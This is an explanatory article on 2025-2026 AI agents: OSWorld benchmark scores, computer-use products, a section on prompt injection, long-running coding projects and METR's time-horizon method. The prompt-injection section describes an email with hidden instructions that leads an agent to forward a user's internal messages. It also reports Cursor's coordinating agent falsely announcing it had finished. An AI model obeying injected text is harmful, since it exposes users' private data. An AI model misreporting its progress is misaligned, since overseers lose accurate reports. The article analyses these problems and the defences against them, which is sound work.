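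In July 2025 the group replaced the tasks with a corrected set, announced in XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). A June 2026 comparison by R&D World (2026) listed five scores from leading models on the corrected set, from 78.7% to 85.4%, all above the 2024 human result. The human participants worked on the uncorrected tasks, so comparing their result with these scores is only approximate, but the models' rise from 12% to 85% is far too big for the corrections to explain.

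It is less clear what the models got better at. Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the intended clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts. Many instructions are moderately ambiguous, so part of the score depends on guessing the intended meaning. About 10% of the tasks contain errors serious enough to make them invalid, a rate Epoch AI considers normal for a benchmark. It concludes that differences between reported scores are hard to interpret. If a similar share of bad tasks remains, scores in the mid-eighties may be close to the highest an agent can legitimately get.

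The tasks were also short. The median one takes a person about two minutes, and few involve more than one or two applications. An agent could do well on all of them and still be unable to complete a longer task, such as filing an expense claim.

### OSWorld 2.0

Filing an expense claim is one of the tasks in the successor, which XLANG Lab released in June 2026. The agent starts with a guide to the company's reimbursement rules and an awkward old web portal. It has to find the right amounts in a messy collection of receipts, match them to emails and bank charges, and look up the employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. Two of the records also conflict, and the agent is supposed to ask the user about this before submitting anything.

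The benchmark has 108 tasks like this, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. XLANG Lab built its own copies of 31 web services, including an email inbox, a bank and a team chat, so that every agent works under the same conditions and the scripts can inspect the result. A second AI model plays the user and answers the agent's questions using a fixed set of facts.

The scoring also changed from pass or fail to partial credit for checkpoints in the final state, with an average of 27 checkpoints per task. The new version separately reports the share of tasks with every checkpoint satisfied. Scripts grade most checkpoints, and an AI model judges the rest, such as whether an email is suitable for its recipient. The AI-judged checkpoints make up 11.5% of the total score.

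Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result in June, with 54.8% of the partial credit, but it finished only 20.6% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 got 49.5% and finished 13.0%. *OSWORLD 2.0* attributes most of the failures to agents losing track of constraints, missing messages, guessing when they should have asked, and skipping checks, rather than to clicking errors. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from their own mistakes.

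Opus 4.8 cost about $72 a task and GPT-5.5 about $25. Dividing by the completion rates gives roughly $350 and $200 for each task the agent finished. Even $200 is a lot to pay for an hour and a half of office work, especially since someone would have to check every task to find the ones done correctly.

The new benchmark answers some of the criticism of the old one, because XLANG Lab had two people complete each task and searched for ways to earn credit dishonestly. For example, a script that checked only the waypoints of a walking route would also have accepted a driving route. But about 90% of the tasks came from a small team of trained annotators who learned much of the software from tutorials, so the tasks may not resemble the work of people who use it daily. Only six tasks test whether the agent asks the user a question, and only ten change while the agent works. These two groups overlap,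 and an agent could fail every task in both and still get an excellent score. GPT-5.5's tendency to use code also suggests the terminal problem remains.

### How much of the work a score stands for

By autumn, the scores had risen a great deal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the technical report that accompanied the model in September, gives it 77.9% on OSWorld 2.0 with partial credit. The share of tasks it finished was 41.7%. Both figures are averages over five runs. They imply how far it got in the tasks it didn't finish. If $s$ is the share of tasks finished and $u$ is the average credit on the others, then

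$$\text{partial score} = s + (1 - s)\,u,$$

and with 0.779 and 0.417 this gives $u \approx 0.62$. When Fable 5.1 failed a task, it had typically done more than half of it.

A partly correct result may help or harm the user, depending on the task. If an agent makes 62% of the corrections to a spreadsheet and lists the ones it missed, the user has a useful start. But the finance department will return a reimbursement claim with only 62% of the details right, and the user may have been better off without it.

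The two best-known scores of the autumn, OpenAI's 72.6% for Astra on OSWorld 2.0 and Anthropic's 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1, both include partial credit for unfinished tasks. Neither launch table lists the share of tasks the model finished. If version 2.1 scores tasks the same way as 2.0, and Fable 5.2's unfinished tasks average 62% as its predecessor's did, then it finished about 72% of its tasks. If they average 75%, it finished about 57%. The second estimate may be closer, because the average credit on unfinished tasks had already risen between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1.

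On version 2.1 of the benchmark, Fable 5.2 leads Astra by just under ten points, with Astra at 79.5% in Anthropic's table. The gap between the two companies' headline scores is almost 17 points, but those scores come from different versions. Anthropic's product page doesn't explain what changed in 2.1, so the seven-point rise in Astra's score might reflect easier tasks, repaired tasks or a different setup.

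All the partial scores that the two companies have published for recent models fit in a small table.

| Model | 2.0, offline set, official settings | 2.0, Anthropic's run | 2.1, offline set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 77.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | – | 81.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | 79.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | 75.4% | – |
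| Claude Fable 5 | – | 72.9% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | – | – |

Only scores in the same column are comparable. The offline set leaves out the tasks that need internet access. Opus 5's scores in the first two columns are five points apart, although both come from the August release of the tasks. Anthropic had applied the benchmark authors' later corrections and some of its own, which it reported to them. OpenAI notes that it used the official settings instead of Anthropic's modified tasks and grading. Both choices are defensible, but the difference they make is larger than Astra's 2.4-point lead over Opus 5 in OpenAI's table.

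Anthropic scored a task as zero whenever Fable 5.1's safeguards interrupted it, so the model may be somewhat more capable than its score suggests. Customers would run into the same safeguards, so the lower score is probably the right one to use.

### Forty minutes a task

According to OpenAI's launch post, Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0 and Sol took about 75. A skilled person needs a median of about 96 minutes. A year earlier, Abhyankar and colleagues had called computer-use agents practically unusable because they were so slow. If OpenAI's figures are right, that objection no longer applies to long tasks.

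These times need to be compared with care. OpenAI estimated the times by simulating how long each step would take. Its figure is for the offline set, while the human median covers all 108 tasks. Most importantly, the agent earned 72.6% of the partial credit in its 40 minutes, while the person's 96 minutes are for a finished job. Finding out which quarter of an expense claim is wrong could easily take the 56 minutes that the agent saved.

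An agent that nobody has to watch takes little of its owner's attention, however long it works. OpenAI changed the harness in Codex to speed up computer use. With Astra in the new harness, tasks on the web-browsing benchmark Mind2Web took a little over half as long as with Sol in the old one. For short errands such as moving one meeting, a person who knows the software is probably still faster.

### From Project Mariner to an agent with its own mailbox

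Products have followed the technology fairly closely, and their makers have usually been frank about the limits. Google released Project Mariner, its browser agent, to selected testers in December 2024. In May 2025 it moved Mariner from the user's browser to virtual machines in its data centres, where it could handle up to ten tasks at once, and offered it to US subscribers to the Ultra plan, which cost about $250 a month. Google later offered developers the same browser control through its Gemini API, and Mariner mattered mainly as a prototype for that service.

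OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025 as a research preview for American subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan. It was meant to do errands on the web, such as ordering groceries or booking a table, in a browser that ran on OpenAI's machines. It handed control back to the user for passwords, payment details and the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. OpenAI warned that it had trouble with complicated interfaces, such as those for managing calendars, so it would have been a poor choice for the design review. OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT agent in July and closed the separate site at the end of August.

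ChatGPT agent combined Operator's browser with a terminal and the research tool that OpenAI already sold. The combination was sensible because agents gain a lot from not having to click. It was available to more people than Operator, including subscribers to the $20 Plus plan, who were limited to 40 requests a month at launch. It asked for permission before making a purchase or taking another consequential step, and on some sensitive sites the user had to keep watching. This supervision meant the agent saved users much less time, but OpenAI had good reason to be cautious about giving a new system access to people's email.

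By Astra's launch in September 2026, OpenAI was describing these protections as part of Codex and a product called ChatGPT Work. Computer use had changed from a separate product into something a general assistant does when needed. OpenAI now promises that Astra can handle many time-consuming chores "faster than you can", which it could not plausibly have said of Operator.

Google took the idea further with Gemini Spark, a personal agent that keeps running when the user's laptop is shut. Digital Watch's *Google launches Gemini 3.5 with advanced agentic AI capabilities* reports that it is meant to help people with digital tasks and act "under their direction". That phrase leaves unclear how much direction the agent gets while the user is asleep.

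In October 2026 Google announced a workplace agent, which it described as "a single universal agent for work", always on and with its own Gmail account (Hale, 2026, *Google reveals Gemini Agents*). Google's earlier assistants acted from inside the user's browser or account, whereas colleagues could presumably email this one. Such an agent can do much of its work by calling Google's own applications directly, and would need the screen mainly for other companies' software. The mailbox may matter more than its use of the screen, because it also lets strangers write to the agent.

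### Prompt injection

When an assistant summarises an inbox, the model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of the emails as one sequence of tokens. It is supposed to follow the rules and the request, and only read the emails. But nothing in the sequence reliably marks which words it should follow, so if an email contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may carry it out, which is called prompt injection.

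In an example from Anthropic, an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages to a certain address. When the user asks the agent to summarize the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had asked it to. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without knowing who the victims are.

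An agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf, and assistants such as Spark are useful because they can do both. By contrast, a chatbot that reads a malicious email can at worst write a misleading summary. Computer use increases the exposure because anything on the screen becomes part of the model's input, including advertisements, product reviews, document comments and text in images.

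Database programmers once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into web forms and poorly written programs ran them. The standard fix is to send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. In August 2025 Willison (2025) quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks."

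In an essay that Willison (2025) quoted in October, Schneier and Barath Raghavan describe the weaknesses of the obvious fixes. A developer can put special markers around untrusted text, but an attacker can include the same markers. The developer can train the model to rank some instructions above others, but the attacker will claim the higher rank. A second model that checks the first can also be attacked. In long-running agents, memory is a further problem. If the harness summarises an old conversation to save space, the summary may retain the malicious instruction, but if it deletes the history, the agent forgets its work.

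The argument is convincing about guarantees but less informative about how often attacks succeed in practice, where the companies have made real progress. In August 2025, Anthropic tried 123 test attacks on an early version of its agent for the Chrome browser. They succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new defences and 11.2% with them. In November of that year, it reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 in its browser tests, and added that this was still a meaningful risk. These percentages come from different tests of older models, so they show the direction of the improvement more reliably than its size. In September 2026, Anthropic described Fable 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of these attacks. Opus 4.8 may partly explain that result, because in some test cases Fable's safeguards passed the request to that older model.

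Even if an malicious email works on only 1% of agents, an attacker who sends it to a thousand inboxes will cause about ten people to lose their messages, and can send a slightly different email the next day. Measured rates also depend on how hard the testers try, and a determined criminal may find an approach that they didn't test.

The companies do not promise to eliminate the problem. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote about the agent in its Atlas browser that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", and compared it to scams and social engineering. Anthropic calls prevention one of its highest priorities and reports how often attacks succeed, which is consistent with hoping to reduce the danger rather than remove it. The comparison with scams is reasonable up to a point, since firms let employees use email even though some fall for fraudulent messages. But copies of one model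 may all share the same weakness, while employees differ in what they will believe.

If a model will sometimes follow instructions from the wrong person, it makes sense to limit what it can do when that happens, for example by adding a check outside the model. OpenAI's Auto-review system examines an agent's actions and can block them. In the company's internal test of computer use, Auto-review reduced the rate of unintended outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3% for Sol and from 2.4% to 1.8% for Astra. It evidently helps much more when a model's initial rate is high, though OpenAI's figures don't separate prompt injection from other causes.

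Permissions matter at least as much. An agent that can read the inbox but can't send anything outside the company would fail to forward the stolen messages, however persuasive the email. The separate Gmail account for Google's workplace agent could help in the same way if an employer gives it access only to the mail and documents a task needs. If the employer connects it to everything for convenience, the account adds little protection and mostly gives attackers another address where they can send malicious emails.

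## Runs that last hours or days

In September 2025 Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stayed focused on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the model could work on its own for longer than any earlier Claude. On its page for Fable 5.2, the company now says the model can handle days of loosely defined engineering work and use more than a thousand subagents. It also says that on long jobs the model sets up checks on its own work and points out findings it can't repeat. Anthropic doesn't say which jobs took days or what share of them succeeded.

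Without those details, a run's length in hours is hard to interpret, partly because it depends on how fast a company serves the model. The newsletter Latent.Space, which had early access to GPT-6 Astra and generous usage limits from OpenAI, measured it at 33 tokens a second. At Astra's output price, that is about 119,000 tokens and $5.94 an hour, the basis for the newsletter's headline about an AI engineer for under $6 an hour. The calculation seems to leave out the cost of the tokens the model reads. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as quick, at twice the price. If a 30-hour run were spent entirely on generating output, fast mode could cut it to 12 hours without changing the work.

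A better model may also need less time. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra outscored GPT-5.6 Sol while taking roughly half as long per task. Running time differs from the time horizon, which measures a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it. Long-running work can still involve a person. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* describes a user who keeps coming back to review the results and start the next step.

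### Keeping a run going

An agent's context window fills up in much less than a day. According to the software company Unblocked (2026), a default session in OpenAI's Codex has about 258,400 usable tokens, a quarter of what the newest models accept through the API. At 33 tokens a second, Astra's output alone would fill that in a little over two hours. Test results and files also take up space, so the window would fill sooner.

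Suppose an agent is investigating a payment test that sometimes fails. In its second hour it tries a longer timeout, which doesn't help, but the test output shows that two processes are writing to the same file. When the context window fills, compaction might summarize all this as "longer timeout had no effect". After a few more compactions that line may be gone too, and the agent may try the longer timeout again.

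With Astra, OpenAI introduced another method for Codex. The agent keeps notes that carry over from one context window to the next, so the harness doesn't have to summarize the same history repeatedly. Earlier windows remain searchable. In the payment example, the agent might note that the timeout made no difference and that the shared file is the likely cause. If it later needs the exact error, which isn't in the notes, it can search for the original test output.

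*Codex CLI v0.153.0* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how the software's harness gives the model a count of its remaining tokens, so it can finish a piece of work before the context window fills up. The model can also call a tool that opens a fresh window with no summary of the earlier work, keeping only the starting material, such as the developer's instructions and the project's instruction file. Vaughan warns that the new window leaves out decisions made along the way. Search can recover them, but only if the model identifies a need to search.

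The method was experimental at launch, off by default and limited to certain ChatGPT subscribers, though OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks. OpenAI's launch post doesn't compare long jobs with and without it. Some evidence for the general idea comes from Scroll, a research system from Alibaba and Columbia University in which the model writes code to fetch the parts of its history it needs. Vaughan reports that Scroll scored 86.7% on one benchmark of long tasks, 37.4 points above the previous best agent. But Scroll is different software, so Codex users may not see the same gain.

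During a long run, the record of what an agent may do can also be lost. Codex has a separate reviewer, Guardian, that approves or refuses risky actions. Vaughan writes that before September's update, compaction could erase Guardian's record of its decisions, so Guardian might reconsider an action it had already refused. When an agent runs unattended overnight, this seems more serious than a forgotten timeout.

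Even with good notes, an agent needs an outside signal to know whether it is making progress. In software, that signal is usually a set of tests. Developers also restart agents regularly, because a fresh copy with good notes often does better than an old one stuck on a bad idea. Two public projects from early 2026 relied heavily on these methods.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

A C compiler translates programs written in C into instructions a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, explains how he had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write one from scratch. The project took two weeks and just under $20,000 in model use, and produced 100,000 lines of Rust code. Carlini is unusually open about what went wrong.

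No agent worked for two weeks. Carlini's harness was a simple endless loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended, and it went through nearly 2,000 sessions. Even if all 16 agents had run around the clock, the average session would have lasted only

$$\frac{16 \times 14 \times 24\ \text{hours}}{2{,}000} \approx 2.7\ \text{hours}.$$

Each session began in a clean environment with no memory of the others. The agent read the progress files, picked a task and claimed it by writing a text file in a shared folder, so that the other agents would choose something else. When it finished, it merged its work with the other agents' changes and deleted the text file. There was no lead agent. The loop was supposed to run forever, but one agent ended its own run by accidentally shutting down the program that ran the loop.

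Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' environment. He looked for good compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs, and designed new tests to catch the mistakes he saw the agents make. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to stop that. He also had to allow for what he calls "time blindness". Left alone, Claude would "happily spend hours running tests instead of making progress", so he gave it an option to run a random 1% or 10% of the tests.

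More agents didn't always help either. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could take a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was effectively one giant test, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini got around this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random few with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed, Claude's compiler had mishandled something in those few files, and the agents could again work on different bugs.

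The compiler can build a working Linux for three families of processor, as well as the databases SQLite and Postgres, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. The agents had no internet access. Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same project. The first versions of Opus 4 could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 could pass large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program.

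Claude's compiler also has serious faults. Linux on ordinary PC processors starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and the code the compiler generated for this stage was over 60 kilobytes, against a limit of 32. It calls GCC for that part, which Carlini describes as cheating. Its own assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so he used GCC's for the demonstration. Even with every optimisation switched on, it produces slower code than GCC with none. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but had only partial success, and new features and fixes often broke things that had worked.

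*The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises a review of the compiler by Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler toolkit LLVM. Lattner was generally impressed, and argued that design and stewardship matter more once AI automates the writing of code.

The $20,000 paid for 2 billion tokens of input and 140 million of output. That is 1,400 output tokens for each line of the finished compiler. A line of Rust is perhaps a dozen tokens long, so nearly all the output was something else, such as reasoning, tool calls and code that a later session replaced. The figure also excludes Carlini's time. It may still be a bargain, as he believes, but few projects have thorough test suites and a finished rival product to compare against. A company that wants a new booking system would have to write the tests itself, and the agents would build whatever passed those tests.

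### Cursor's browser

In January 2026, Michael Truell, chief executive of Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, announced that AI agents had worked for a week without human intervention and built a web browser that "kind of works". Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, reports that his post drew over 6 million views. Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the browser, called FastRender, wrote in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents produced over a million lines of code in about 1,000 files. He told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that around 2,000 agents were running at once at the peak.

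Nobody steered the agents during the run, and Lin could only stop them. Before that, though, he had spent weeks finding an arrangement that worked, and *Towards self-driving codebases* describes several that didn't. He first had one model write a detailed plan and kept prompting it to continue, but it lost track of the work and declared success far too early. He then tried equal agents that claimed tasks in a shared file, much as Carlini's did. They held their claims for too long or forgot to release them, and 20 agents got through about as much work as one to three. They also avoided the hard problems. A later version put one agent in charge of everything, but it would sleep at random, stop starting new workers and falsely announce that it had finished.

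In the final design, a planner divides up the project but writes no code. It can hand parts to subplanners, which divide them further. Workers each take one task, complete it in their own copy of the code and send back a report with any concerns. The agents could consult the official web standards and compare screenshots of their browser with pictures of how a page should look. Lin also revised his instructions between runs. For example, the agents did not prioritize speed until he explicitly asked for it and enforced time limits.

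Two days after Lin's announcement, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the browser's published code wouldn't compile. The most recent version failed with 34 errors, and none of the 100 most recent commits (saved sets of changes) compiled cleanly. Cursor had linked to the code without identifying a version that worked.

Lin answered on the forum Hacker News under the name wilsonzlin. He said the system sometimes left the code incomplete but did converge, and that he had merged a newer snapshot that fixed the build. Another commenter asked how he had repaired it and questioned who had made the commits, so it's uncertain how much of the repair the agents did themselves.

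Cursor had deliberately allowed small errors, which partly explains the broken commits. When Lin required every commit to be perfect, a single typo could halt hundreds of agents as they all tried to fix it. He instead accepted a steady rate of minor errors and concluded that the code would need a final clean-up before release. At its peak the system made about 1,000 commits an hour, so 100 broken commits in a row could represent as little as six minutes of work. They don't prove that the browser never compiled. But Cursor presented the browser to the public without doing the clean-up that its own method required.

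After the fix, Willison built the browser on his own computer and got a working window (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. His own site was legible, but a stray quotation mark appeared several times. Truell had said the browser "kind of works", and by then that was about right. JavaScript, which most modern sites need, didn't work at all, because one of the agents had switched it off while others were still building it.

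Critics also objected to Truell's claim that the browser's rendering engine was "from-scratch". The agents used parts of Servo, an existing browser engine, for some jobs, such as reading a page's code, and an outside library called Taffy for some kinds of page layout, but they wrote much of the rest. The Hacker News commenter nindalf found the Servo components among the code the browser relied on and called the result Servo "with extra steps", which overstates the borrowing. Willison thought the browser's glitches showed that it wasn't just a wrapper around a finished engine. Lin conceded that the agents could have written some of the borrowed parts themselves, and he began removing those parts. In a later run he listed the libraries the agents must not use, which solved the problem.

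The criticism of the code's quality is harder to dismiss. Buntz (2026), in *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor*, reports that Gregory Terzian, a Servo maintainer, called the code "a tangle of spaghetti" with a design that could never support a real browser engine. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gives the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which puts it among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees. Changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built system. The firm sells the tool that produced these scores, but its findings agree with Terzian's assessment, and Lin himself wrote that an early version's architecture was unfit to grow into a full browser.

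Sources disagree about the browser's size. Truell put it at more than 3 million lines, while Cursor's chief operating officer later said 1.3 million. Buntz counted 3.16 million, including third-party code, test files and the agents' own notes. The Software Improvement Group estimates that "over 3 million lines" represents 110 person-years of work, but this probably includes code the agents only copied. A high line count may also be a bad sign. In The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, the engineer Oliver Medhurst calls the browser "incredibly bloated". He points out that Servo and another independent browser, Ladybird, do much more with about a million lines each.

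Cursor hasn't published the cost. The Software Improvement Group repeats an estimate of 10 to 20 trillion tokens, or several million dollars at list prices. That looks high for the week-long run alone. A screenshot in Willison's interview shows that a group of about 120 agents had used 13.4 billion tokens in 46 hours. At the same rate, 2,000 agents would use about 0.8 trillion in a week. The larger figure may include earlier runs, since Lin wrote of "trillions of tokens" in total. Even 0.8 trillion is more than 300 times the number of tokens used on the compiler.

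Embedding-shapes then built a rival browser in three days by directing a single Codex agent. It has 20,000 lines of code, displays basic web pages and uses none of the outside Rust libraries that Cursor's agents had relied on. Willison (2026), in *4 posts tagged “browser-challenge”*, calls it "really impressive" and puts Cursor's version at about 1.6 million lines, 80 times as many. Cursor was aiming for a much more complete browser and wanted to learn how to coordinate thousands of agents, while embedding-shapes had a person guiding the work. But for displaying simple pages, three days with one agent and an attentive person was clearly the better approach.

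Bill Chen, an engineer at OpenAI, told Goldman that the length of task a system can accomplish autonomously and coherently is a "very good indicator" of its intelligence. That seems reasonable if the system does accomplish the task. Cursor's week-long run didn't fully do so, and Cursor engineer Jonas Nelle said of the resulting browser that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today". Lin reported that his agents still occasionally ran for far too long and needed periodic fresh starts, so a longer run doesn't necessarily mean that the agents achieved more.

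### A migration in one day

Anthropic says the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 in early testing to carry out a migration across a 50-million-line Ruby codebase in a day. A migration moves existing software to a new version, tool or way of doing things. According to Anthropic, a whole team would have needed over two months to do the work by hand.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how the changes were checked, who reviewed them or whether they went into use, and it gives no test results or error count. It also doesn't give the number of lines changed. Fifty million is the size of the whole codebase, and a migration can affect every part of it while changing only a small fraction of the lines. The two months are an estimate of work that nobody did. A company that handles other people's payments presumably tested the changes thoroughly, but that may have happened after that day.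 If engineers then spent three weeks reviewing them, the saving would still be large, but far smaller than the comparison of one day with two months suggests.

The claim is plausible because migrations suit agents. Much of the work is making similar changes in thousands of places, which subagents can do in parallel, and the existing tests show whether the software still behaves as before. The agents also don't have to invent an architecture, which is the part they got wrong with the browser.

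The same announcement describes a longer run. Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, spent over a week on a genomics project with only high-level human input. It gathered data on millions of cells from 138 animal species and trained a model to recognise cells that do the same job in different animals. This model outperformed one recently published in the journal *Science*, despite being 100 times smaller. The comparison with a published model makes this evidence somewhat better than that for the Stripe run, though Anthropic had not yet released the results for others to check.

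Cursor had reported a migration in January, in which agents replaced Solid, a toolkit for building user interfaces, with another called React. It took over three weeks, with 266,000 lines added and 193,000 removed. The migration ran more than twenty times as long as Stripe's, but it wasn't necessarily twenty times harder, because Cursor was using older models and neither company has said how many agents it used on its migration. In Cursor's report, Lin wrote that the new code was passing its automated tests but "still needs careful review".

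## Measuring the length of task an agent can finish

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, not by how long an agent runs. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and calls this the model's 50% time horizon.

METR introduced the method in March 2025 with a chart showing that time horizons rose exponentially with model release date. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recount in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the New York Times compared the chart to Moore's law and that it helped inspire calls to slow AI development.

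METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, because they look up less and can often write code in one go. An agent with a 12-hour horizon might therefore spend two or three hours completing a task that takes a person 12 hours, or fail it in ten minutes.

### Timing people, then testing models

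Time Horizon 1.1, the suite that METR used for the first half of 2026, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range in length from under a minute to about 30 hours. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, usually about four attempts per task. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three engineers take one, two and four hours, for example, the geometric mean is

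$$(1 \times 2 \times 4)^{1/3} = 2\ \text{hours},$$

while the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow engineer. Failed attempts don't count. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR has no valid timing for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, and uses an expert's figure for those.

The people METR hires have never seen the project before, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who maintains the same software every day might need far less time. METR accepts that its human times probably overestimate how long an expert needs in an ordinary job.

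A task also has to be one coherent piece of work. Moving a thousand meetings at two minutes each takes a person over 30 hours, but METR would call it a two-minute task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each move one. For the same reason, the migration at Stripe may not count as a two-month task. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

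METR first tries a model on a small practice set of tasks to choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in the main set, with a limit on tokens and time. Other language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several people review those runs. Each run counts as either a success or a failure.

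METR fits a curve to these results that predicts the model's chance of success, $p(t)$, on a task with human time $t$:

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t.$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The number $\beta$ is the amount by which it falls each time the task doubles in length, and $\alpha$ sets the overall level. METR estimates both separately for each model, and gives less weight to tasks from large groups of similar ones so that they don't dominate the result. The horizon at any success rate $q$ then follows by solving for $t$:

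$$t_q = 2^{\left(\alpha - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)/\beta}.$$

At 50% the log-odds are zero, so the horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. At 80% the odds are four to one, so the horizon is $2^{(\alpha - \ln 4)/\beta}$.

### The curve for Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 METR estimated a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. Those are 870 and 63 minutes, and two points are enough to recover the whole curve:

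$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\log_2(870/63)} \approx \frac{1.386}{3.79} \approx 0.37, \qquad \alpha = \beta \log_2 870 \approx 3.57.$$

Each doubling in length therefore multiplies the model's odds of success by $e^{-0.37}$, or about 0.69. The curve gives these predictions:

| Human time of the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% |
| 1 hour 3 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 74% |
| 8 hours | 58% |
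| 14 hours 30 minutes | 50% |
| 40 hours | 37% |

The curve falls slowly. At 40 hours, nearly three times the 50% horizon, the predicted success rate is only 13 points lower. Small changes in performance therefore move the horizon a lot. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded on 59% of 14.5-hour tasks instead of 50%, with the same slope, its horizon would have doubled to 29 hours.

On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Two days later Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the number literally. The upper end of the interval is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite.

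Many customers want an agent that succeeds much more often than 80% of the time. Extending the February curve to 95%, where the odds are 19 to 1, gives

$$t_{95} = \frac{870}{2^{\ln 19/0.366}} \approx \frac{870}{264} \approx 3.3\ \text{minutes}.$$

With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and the same 80% horizon, the answer is about four minutes. The February curve gives a 99% horizon of nine seconds, which is too short to usefully describe a model that can do half of the day-long tasks.

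The 95% estimate isn't much better founded. It depends on the model's failures at short tasks, which are rare, so a few faulty tasks can determine the result. If an error in the scoring program makes two of 40 short tasks impossible, no model can honestly score above 95% on the group.

The straight line in the formula is also a problem. Nguyen and Fithian analysed results for 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes, a range that includes the 3.3-minute estimate, were all about equally hard for AI. If a model's chance of success hardly changes between a 3-minute task and a 25-minute one, a tiny difference in its scores could move the 95% horizon from 3 minutes to 25. The extrapolation supports only the conclusion that the 95% horizon was far shorter than an hour.

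The two statisticians replaced the straight line with a flexible curve shared by all the models. On all 12 measures they tried, the curve was better than the line at predicting results left out of the fitting, though much of the gain came from older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Under their curve, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

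This problem affects the chart less than it may appear to. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's underlying ability instead of its horizon and rescaled the result, they got almost exactly METR's chart. METR's method evidently ranks the models well and captures how far apart they are in ability, even where the minutes and hours on the axis are doubtful.

### Too few long tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. By then, these tasks were too easy to measure the company models well. In January, METR had enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number taking eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, along with a result for an early version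 of Claude Mythos Preview.

Many of the long tasks also have uncertain lengths. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* discloses that it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Timing more of them was presumably too expensive. Four attempts at a 30-hour task take up to 120 hours of a professional's time, and some attempts will fail and produce no usable timing.

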